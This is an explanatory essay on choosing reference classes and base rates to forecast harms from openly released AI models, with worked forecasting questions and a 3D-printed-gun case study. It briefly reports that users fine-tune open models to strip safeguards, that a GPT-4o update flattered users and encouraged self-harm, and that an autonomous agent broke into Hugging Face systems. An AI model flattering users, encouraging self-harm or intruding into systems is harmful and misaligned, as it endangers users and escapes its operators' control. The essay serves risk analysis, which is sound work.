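# Choosing reference classes when forecasting harms from openly released AI models

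## Open-weight models, base rates and reference classes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall. People who must decide whether to accept such releases want to know how much harm the models will do, but the most capable models are too new to have much of a record. One way to forecast the harm is to look at how similar cases turned out. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is the reference class. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that set, per case or per year.

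It is hard to decide which past cases are "similar" to an open-weight model. Such a model has something in common with exploit code (a program that demonstrates or carries out an attack on a software flaw), commercial gene synthesis, encryption software, free scientific programs and earlier AI models. Each has a different history from which a forecaster could calculate a base rate.

### What an open release allows and what it removes

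An AI model turns its input into output using a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, the weights define how the model behaves, and producing them is very resource-intensive. Whoever has a copy of them therefore has most of what the developer paid for. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model.

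Anyone can run an open-weight model on private hardware, where no one else sees the requests, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. An open-weight release is often less complete than an open-source one. Many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit open weights with widening research and making power less concentrated. They give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system nearly as capable as the best available.

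The same paper explains how releasing a model's weights weakens the developer's safeguards. Companies that run closed models usually filter requests and answers to block harmful ones. A developer can ship such filters with an open-weight model, but users can switch them off. Safeguards trained into the weights last longer, but users can undo them in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. Casper (2025), in the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that users had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

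A company that serves a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and they mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

An open release differs from a closed one mainly in that the developer cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer or hosting site can stop distributing such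 a model, which makes it much harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

Two of these losses directly affect forecasting. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so they cannot end the period during which harm can occur, and a forecast cannot assume that somebody will notice a problem and withdraw the model. Without central monitoring, researchers struggle to find out how people use these models, so a low count of recorded harms may partly reflect how few people were in a position to record them.

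### The inside view and the outside view

Planners can use a base rate to forecast how far a road will run over budget. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the distribution of cost overruns for 172 completed road projects. Four-fifths of them overran by 32% or less, so the base rate of a worse overrun is one in five. A planner who knows only that a motorway is expected to cost £100 million can therefore estimate the chance that it will cost more than £132 million at about 20%. A planner willing to accept a 50% chance of going over budget would set aside £115 million.

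Most people forecast from the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the steps that remain. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this habit the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The alternative, the outside view, is to set those details aside and reason from the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, and that forecasts based on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. Flyvbjerg traces the underlying idea to work that Kahneman published with Amos Tversky in 1979.

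Flyvbjerg retells an example from Kahneman's own life. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would still take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage. He said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. This conflicted with his own written estimate, but he had not connected the two until somebody asked. The team ignored the forecast based on other teams and carried on. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

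This story is limited evidence for the outside view. The second forecast rested on one man's memory of an unstated number of teams, and Kahneman attributed its accuracy to luck in a later account for the McKinsey Quarterly. He also wrote there that the outside view gives a roughly correct forecast only if the reference class is properly chosen.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, establishes how outcomes were distributed in that class, and then places the new project in the distribution. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the procedure in 2004. That October, consultants applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for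 a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, they needed to add 40%, for a total of £357 million, to have a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance. Forecasters later applied the method to much larger projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) names London's £16 billion Crossrail as the most expensive of these.

Even in this well-measured field, the choice of reference class matters. Flyvbjerg's classification puts guided buses that run on wheels with roads and those that run on tracks with railways. For an even chance of staying within budget, a project estimated at £100 million therefore needs £115 million if it is classed with roads and £140 million if it is classed with railways.

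Flyvbjerg admits two weaknesses in the method, both serious for AI. Past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes that lie outside every precedent, and the right class is harder to choose when the technology is new. He replies that most projects are new only to the people planning them and rely on well-known techniques. That is a fair defence of the method for tram lines but a much weaker one for open-weight models, because the technology itself is new.

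### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a reference class in the nineteenth century, long before anyone used reference classes to budget for railways. He observed that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that nothing about the individual determines which class is the right one. In his invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. A thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer belongs to all three groups.

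Venn advised preferring a class whose members share as many attributes as possible with the individual, as long as the class is large enough to give stable statistics. In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach turned this into a rule that forecasters should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule works tolerably well when each class contains the next, as with men, Englishmen and fifty-year-old Englishmen. The forecaster can then keep narrowing the class until going further would leave too few cases.

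It fails when the classes merely overlap. Venn's example was a consumptive Englishman (a man with tuberculosis) who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living there, while nine in ten consumptives benefit. Both statistics can be true, and both apply to him. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state the general condition formally. Let *e* be the case, *F* the outcome, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ two classes that both contain *e*. The problem arises when neither class lies wholly inside the other and

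Pr(*F* | *S*₁) ≠ Pr(*F* | *S*₂).

In the Madeira case, the probability of harm is 0.9 if the reference class is Englishmen and at most 0.1 if it is consumptives. Separate figures for consumptive Englishmen would resolve the conflict, but the forecaster may have none. Venn thought that in practice people would go by the figure for consumptives, since the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace has. That choice depends on a belief about causes, which, as Venn noted, comes from outside the two statistics.

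In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the problem is not confined to frequentism, which defines probability as the rate at which something happens in a class. He finds versions of it in the main rival accounts: the classical (probability as a share of equally possible outcomes), the logical (the support that evidence lends a claim), the propensity (a physical tendency) and the subjectivist (a person's degree of belief). The subjectivist account is the most relevant to forecasters, many of whom would say their numbers express only their own confidence. To base that confidence on evidence, they still have to decide which frequencies should guide it. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that "the probability of harm" is incomplete until somebody adds "given membership of this class". He concedes that this does not settle which condition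 to use when one has to act.

Two recent replies are more hopeful. Roth and Tolbert point out that insurers and hospitals make thousands of predictions at a time. If two statistical models disagree about a sizeable share of patients, an analyst can compare both models' predictions for those patients with what happened. The comparison will show that at least one model was wrong, and correcting it reduces the disagreement. But this method needs many cases, and Roth and Tolbert say it does not work for a single one.

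Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a reference class problem to solve. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces the situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Other doctors might have used another category. Höltgen judges a method by whether its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they add up to the number of events that occur. If a method gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, about 60 should happen. This is a sensible standard for a forecaster with many resolved questions, but it gives little help with rare and severe harms, where a class may hold only a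 handful of events and a badly calibrated method can seem well calibrated for years.

Forecasting harm from openly released AI is much closer to judging a single case than to insuring thousands, and the policy dispute of July 2026 shows how one case can fit overlapping reference classes. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with dozens of corporate signatories, likened open weights to open-source software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he did not want a ban, but pointed to biological attack, where he fears that defence will be far slower than offence. Both comparisons fit the same model, since its weights are code that many people can inspect and improve, and if it is capable enough it can also help an attacker. Neither class contains the other, and no one has a long record of things that belong to both. Axios, in *Big Tech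 lines up in support of open-weight AI*, noted that how a company makes money can help predict which side it takes. A forecaster who picks a class after seeing the answer it gives can likewise be suspected of choosing it for that answer.

It is safest to work in a fixed order. The forecaster first states the question, with a date and a threshold for what counts as harm. The forecaster then checks whether each proposed analogue (a single past technology or release) is comparable in the respects that cause harm, and only afterwards considers its record. Next, the forecaster calculates a separate estimate for each class that remains, which shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class, and pools the estimates into one probability. Finally, the forecaster adjusts that probability for what current models can do that the older technologies could not. Two questions illustrate the procedure,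 one about cyberattacks and one about epidemics that people cause. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count by the year, while human-caused epidemics are so rare that a single disputed case can change the rate.

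## Stating the forecast question before choosing a class

"How much harm will open-weight models do?" is too vague to forecast. Two people can give different answers and never find out whether they disagree about the world or had different events in mind. A forecaster has to specify the type of harm, how severe it must be to count, the period in which it must happen, the unit (per release, per year or per user), and what the harm is being compared with, which is the situation without the release.

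### Two questions to forecast

Question A is about cyberattacks. Within twelve months of a leading open-weight model's release, will public evidence show that attackers used it in a real cyberattack, and will one such attack cause more than $1 billion in damage? Question B is about epidemics. What is the annual probability that people accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, and how much does open release add to that probability?

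An incident in July 2026 shows why Question A must count only cases in which *attackers* used the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased research models as the main driver. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. If Question A covered any real cyberattack involving an open-weight model, this case would count as a yes, even though the open-weight model helped the defenders.

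The wording of Question B comes from a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, summarised in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts predicted that risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests, but that is the effect of the models' capabilities, not of open release alone.

### What each choice changes

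"Cyberattack" can mean finding flaws in software, writing malicious programs or sending fraudulent emails. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often lump such threats together. A forecaster who has software flaws in mind will look up the history of automated testing tools, while one who has fraud in mind will look up phishing. Forecasts of epidemics can be just as ambiguous. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a certain amount of help from AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Anyone who uses those figures to answer Question B leaves out laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes.

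Changing the severity threshold can reverse which group of forecasters seems more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists in biological risk and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent track records) answered the same questions. The specialists expected more uses of biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. The two thresholds in Question A also need different reference classes. Records of misuse are enough for the first part, since a documented attack may cost its victim very little, but the $1 billion part needs data on the size of past losses from cyberattacks.

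Any threshold for a single event also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of institutions repeatedly relying on similar AI recommendations, which may reinforce a bias across many decisions. Neither running question covers such harm, so even perfect answers to both would not give the total harm from open release.

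The time window needs a starting date as well as a length. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered access to its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days before it released the largest version's weights. For Question A, the window starts when anyone can download the weights, although not everyone can use them. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. If the question gives no window, one forecaster may count events in the first year after past releases, while another may count events over the models' whole lifetimes. The lifetime count will usually be higher. It suits a model that cannot be withdrawn after release, but it does not answer a question about twelve months.

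Question A is stated per release, so the forecaster needs a class of past releases and the share of them that led to an attack. Question B is stated per year and needs a class of past years. For some harms, the natural unit is the user. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect accidents such as bad health advice to increase with the number of people exposed. To convert between these units, the forecaster needs to know how many leading models come out each year and how many people use them. The conversion can change the estimate a great deal.

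People most often leave out the comparison world. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could supply information relevant to causing a pandemic, and recommended against letting the weights of such models spread. They had not checked how much of this information was already on the internet. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that RAND and OpenAI then made the comparison and found that people with language models did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Those results apply only to the models of that time, but the disagreement came largely from the missing comparison.

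Williams and colleagues list several possible comparison worlds: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) measures AI's contribution to cyberattacks by comparison with traditional attack methods, which gives the harm from AI in general, not from publishing weights. Question A, as worded, has no comparison world. The answer is yes if attackers use an open-weight model, even if they could have done the same with a closed one. Having no comparison makes the question easier to resolve, but a yes is not evidence that the release made things worse.

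### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen with closed models and existing tools. Forecasters can estimate this kind of addition in two steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, relying heavily on base rates and past cases, and then estimates how much the models add. To isolate the effect of open release, the first estimate would have to include closed models.

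Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different means. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst does not look for evidence that open models add to the risk until the fourth step. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond, and the sixth is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

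Kapoor and colleagues tried this on the automated search for software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had tools for it, and defenders could also pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Companies can monitor closed models more easily, but they may struggle to tell attackers from security researchers, because looking for flaws is not in itself misuse. Defenders could also build AI into their own tools. The paper therefore judged the marginal risk low. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the offense-defense balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) would not change dramatically as models improved.

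They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Such images existed before, but users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and people without expertise could then run the fine-tuned models on a phone or laptop. Victims had already suffered harm, and a plausible defence was hard to find. Both conclusions concern models that nobody can recall or monitor, and they differed because of the type of harm. That is a good reason to specify the type of harm before choosing a class.

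The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that reports of people misusing AI for cyberattacks became more frequent and detailed over the preceding year. The framework's steps are less dated. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of.

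Few people claim to know how risky open models are overall. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department agency NTIA could not conclude whether open models brought more marginal risks than benefits. In 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### Small increases that add up

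The main objection to marginal risk is that each release in a long series can pass the test while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten releases each raise the annual risk by 5% over the previous level, the risk ends up 63% higher. Competition speeds this up. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

The problem is that the baseline can change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every available model, because some existing models lack sufficient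 safeguards and could cause significant harm. A new model would look acceptable compared with those.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) offers two replies. Companies or regulators can first fix a tolerable level of total risk and measure each increase against it. Society can also improve its defences, so that a more capable model adds less risk than it otherwise would. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which favours open release, similarly points out that security companies can fix flaws and suppliers of synthetic DNA can control what they sell.

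Some open-weight developers accept the objection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.ai co-wrote, grants that small increases in risk can compound and recommends periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release. Such reviews are worth little unless somebody measures the total increase. Better defences may well keep the risk down, but a forecaster should look for evidence that those defences are in place.

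The objection rules out a moving baseline, but not comparison in general. For Question B, the baseline is therefore a world where closed models and other tools exist, but no developer has published weights of comparable capability. This baseline captures the combined effect of all such releases, including increases that would look negligible if each release were assessed separately. A government deciding about one further release would need a different and probably smaller number, because the earlier models are already in circulation.

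### Whom withholding delays

Marginal risk depends on what people would use if the developer kept the weights private. A substitute is another route to a comparable capability, such as stealing the weights, training a similar model, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a foreign release. Commey models how quickly different groups find one. Each group acquires substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, so the share that has one after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). An open release gives access to everyone at once. It therefore adds

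*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is the uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task that comes from having the model.

The harm a forecaster can attribute to a release depends on the time window, even for the same model. Commey's baseline rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute without the release. The release adds access for the remaining 39% and 50%, so defenders gain more if the model is equally useful to both groups. After two years, only 15% of adversaries and 25% of defenders would still lack a substitute.

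Opportunistic attackers are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but who have almost no access to substitutes. They therefore gain almost the full uplift from a release. As a result, a release can help defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries and still increase total harm.

The rates are illustrative; nobody has measured them, and other values reverse the result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds access for 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders after a year. Even if adversaries find substitutes faster, they gain more from release if the released AI is sufficiently more useful for attack than for defence. Commey lists six quantities the model needs that are still unmeasured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how much harm opportunistic attackers would do. The model helps identify what a forecaster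 needs to find out, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to release.

It also treats a substitute as something a person either has or lacks, which can be too simple. Williams and colleagues analyze companies that relax safeguards because a competitor's model is equally dangerous. Relaxing them adds no risk of misuse only if bad actors know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. By the same reasoning, an open release may still help the 61% of adversaries who already have a substitute.

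One group of actors can also make misuse easier for another. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An opportunistic attacker then needs no skill in modifying models.

One documented attack by such a person is enough to answer the first part of Question A. Question B depends on whether open release enables people who otherwise could not cause an epidemic to do so, or mainly gives another tool to those who already could. A past technology that spread when its users had plenty of substitutes may be a poor guide to a model that has none.

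## Testing whether a past technology is comparable

A past technology is informative about open-weight models if the causes that produced or prevented its harms also apply to them. The plans for a 3D-printed gun resemble model weights in that both are files anyone can copy. But someone with the plans still has to print and assemble a gun, a manufacturing step that misusing a model doesn't require. A forecaster who relies on the record of harm from 3D-printed guns and overlooks this difference will probably expect too few cyberattacks.

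### Carrying a finding from one setting to another

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply a trial from one city to the people of another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a transfer is legitimate. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can keep the effect for each age group and change only the mix of ages:

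*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), summed over the age groups *z*.

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that researchers assign the treatment, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment cures 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the cure rate there is 16%. If 40% of people in New York are younger, the rate there should be 22%.

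The adjustment can go wrong if *z* is only correlated with the real cause. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency, which varies with age but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the result needs adjusting, but if they score differently because they learn languages younger, it doesn't. The trial data look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability, meaning whether a result can be applied to another population, is "a causal, not statistical notion".

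In their diagrams, they mark each mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming it is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over from one setting to the other. They also say that researchers seldom write such claims down because listing possible differences looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

A forecaster can use this reasoning, but without its guarantees, because nobody ran a randomised trial of releasing encryption or exploit code. For instance, the forecaster might assume that attackers at each skill level will misuse a new tool as often as they misused an old one, and adjust only for the number of people at each level. That assumption fails if the new tool does the skilled part of the work itself, and no adjustment for the mix of users will then correct the forecast.

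### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors that determine whether publishing research increases its misuse. Those on the attackers' side include whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another, and whether they can use it. They have to notice and understand the publication, and it may leave out much of what they need. Sometimes they can also use defensive research to improve an attack, for example by studying a detection system to evade it.

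The people who gain most are therefore those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who is in the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps capable groups that narrowly missed it, whereas model weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

Defenders gain from disclosure only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Someone also has to work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk. Software flaws meet these criteria well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates distribute it, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Locks meet the criteria poorly, as in 2003, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems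 building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against importing disclosure norms from computer security into AI. They trace this habit to the 2019 dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI described its delayed release of the weights as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. One of two students who replicated the model contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Salesforce's chief scientist argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. But the feared misuse of GPT-2 was fake news and fake reviews, which exploit people's trust in what they read, and a software update can't fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

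The warning applies more to fraud than to Question A's attacks on software. Those attacks target code that somebody can patch, so the comparison with computer security is much closer. It is still incomplete, because after one flaw is patched, attackers can use the model to look for another. Published hacking tools are therefore a better analogue than the disclosure of a single flaw.

They also say that researchers should not justify a publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice fits the baseline for Question B, which treats all comparable open releases together.

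### Eight features to compare

The forecaster can start from the analogue's base rate and ask which way each difference should move it.

*Copying and recall.* If a government or company was able to withdraw the past technology, its record understates the harm from an openly released model, which nobody can withdraw. This raises the estimate, more so for long periods than for the twelve months of Question A.

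Forecasters should raise an estimate of harm based on a past technology if that technology required expertise that the model supplies, and lower it if the model is hard to run. Because running a model can take skill, the number of downloads is a poor guide to how many people can use it.

Physical bottlenecks affect the two running questions very differently. A cyberattack may need nothing beyond computers, so an analogue with a physical step gives too low a rate for Question A. Causing an epidemic still takes materials, equipment and laboratory work, so a purely digital analogue such as exploit code gives too high a rate for Question B.

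If defenders can fix the weakness quickly and completely, the estimate of harm falls, but only once people have installed the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote, as a threat where knowledge does not readily produce a defence.

If attackers have more substitutes for the open model than they had for the past technology, the estimate of added risk in Question B goes down. The answer to the first half of Question A hardly changes, because that half doesn't compare the outcome with a world where the model wasn't released.

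A general-purpose model can cause harm in more ways than a tool with one function, so at least one bad outcome is more likely. It can also help defenders in more ways, so we can't tell from generality alone whether total harm will rise.

If users keep improving a technology they have downloaded, the harm recorded in its first years will understate the harm in later years. Shevlane and Dafoe recall the objection that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Because later models soon began to overcome this weakness, Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a whole family of models by how it is likely to develop.

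*Detection.* Attackers who expect to be caught may hold back, so the estimate of harm should be higher when misuse is hard to detect. But Question A requires public evidence for a "yes", so poor detection can make a "yes" less likely even as it increases harm.

One feature can override the rest, so adding the features up as a score would be a mistake. If nobody can obtain a necessary material, how freely the instructions circulate hardly matters. The forecaster needs to identify which features determined the analogue's outcome and check those most carefully.

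### How narrow the class should be

Once the forecaster knows which features matter, they can define the class. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) proposes taking the cases that share all the relevant features with the new one. This refines Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, because it forbids narrowing by irrelevant features. Franklin discusses an American court that had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler named Charles Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a bridge toll collector, but toll collectors were not a sensible class because his job was not a relevant feature.

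Franklin treats a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome. An analyst can measure that correlation in a database of house sales, but half a dozen past technologies are too few to measure it. The analyst has to choose their relevant features based on prior beliefs about causes, and Franklin wants a committee of experts or cross-examination to test those beliefs.

A different rule is to choose the class that predicts best. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, compares choosing a class with fitting a curve to scattered points. A very narrow class, like a curve that wiggles through every point, captures accidents that will not recur. A very broad class misses real differences, as a straight line does when the points follow a bend. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng argues that courts can use them to choose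 the better of two proposed classes without finding the best one possible.

Franklin considers this workable but doubts that simplicity is what makes a prediction good. He also describes cross-validation, in which the analyst leaves out one case and checks how well the others predict it. A forecaster could leave out encryption, predict its harms from the remaining technologies and compare the prediction with the record. With so few technologies, this would expose only large errors.

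Both rules involve a trade-off between similarity and sample size. If the cases are independent, the average squared error from using a class's observed rate as a forecast is

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

where *p* is the true rate in the class, *n* is the number of cases and *b* is the gap between *p* and the true rate for the new case. A less similar class makes *b* larger. A smaller class makes the second term larger.

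Suppose the true chance of some harm from a new release is 30%. A narrow class has a true rate of 35% but contains only four cases, while a broad class has a true rate of 45% and contains forty. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 24 percentage points for the narrow class and 17 for the broad one, so the broad class gives the better forecast even though it is less similar. If the narrow class had ten cases, its error would fall to about 16 points, slightly below that of the broad class. In practice the forecaster does not know *b*, but can use the feature test to judge it.

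Small classes are especially misleading about rare disasters. If ten past releases caused none, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Earlier open-weight models share most of the features of a new one, but there are few of them and they are less capable. Wider classes have more cases but can give conflicting estimates. Franklin regards the problem of combining such classes as unsolved, although *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable conclusion is often possible without data on how the classes overlap.

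### Published files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013, the American group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a study of how right-wing extremists have used such weapons. The State Department demanded that the group withdraw the plans, but copies remained on file-sharing sites. In this respect, the release closely resembles that of an open-weight model.

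The physical side of 3D-printed guns is not comparable to openly released AI models. The research network GNET (2022) found that printing a gun still took considerable time and effort, and that extremists used printed guns to supplement existing threats rather than replace them. People also had an older substitute, because armed groups were making guns in workshops long before 3D printers existed.

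Defenders have been slow to respond to 3D-printed guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (ABC News, 2026) describes a New York law, signed thirteen years after the Liberator, that could require manufacturers to equip printers to recognise and reject gun parts. The requirement will not start before 2029, and will start later if experts find it unfeasible. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California's version exempts existing machines and depends on a technical standard that does not yet exist.

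The table applies the test to Question A, before any look at how much harm the files did.

| Feature | Gun files | Change to the estimate for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and recall | Free to copy, no recall | None |
| Skill | Considerable effort | Up, if the model does the skilled work |
| Physical bottleneck | Printer and materials | Up |
| Defenders' fix | Slow and partial | Down, where patches are quick |
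| Substitutes | Ordinary and homemade guns | Little, since attackers have other tools too |
| Generality | One kind of product | Up |
| Improvement after release | Large over a decade | Little within twelve months |
| Detection | Police can recover the gun | Down, because model use leaves less to find |

Misuse of 3D-printed guns grew only after a long delay. *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022*, a trade-press count, lists one arrest in 2013 and 108 in the first half of 2023. WUFT (2025) reports that police in 20 American cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, still a small share of all recovered guns. A forecaster in 2014 would have found almost no misuse and could easily have concluded that the alarm was baseless. In the meantime, designers improved the guns, and printers became cheap and common. ABC News quotes an industry estimate that the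 number of printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million.

The most dramatic fears took even longer to come true. In 2013, politicians and journalists warned of hijackings and assassinations with printed guns. *Printing Terror* noted in 2024 that neither had happened. It found 35 cases worldwide of right-wing extremists involved with such guns between January 2017 and June 2024, and in 12 of them the suspects had only the files. Later in 2024, someone killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, probably with a 3D-printed gun, according to police. That one case probably made the paper's statement about assassinations out of date within a year.

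A comparison between gun kits and printed guns gives some evidence that it matters whether a technology can be recalled. Polymer80, once the largest maker of kits for untraceable guns, closed in 2024 after lawsuits, state laws and a federal rule, as Smoking Gun's *Glock Named Top Maker of Crime Guns Recovered in US Cities* recounts. The gun-control group Everytown reports that police recoveries of Polymer80 guns have fallen by 43% since 2022, while recoveries of printed guns have risen sharply. Authorities could put pressure on the company, but nobody could withdraw the files used to print guns. The comparison is imperfect because Everytown campaigned for the measures it credits, recoveries of all guns were falling, and some kit buyers may have switched to printers.

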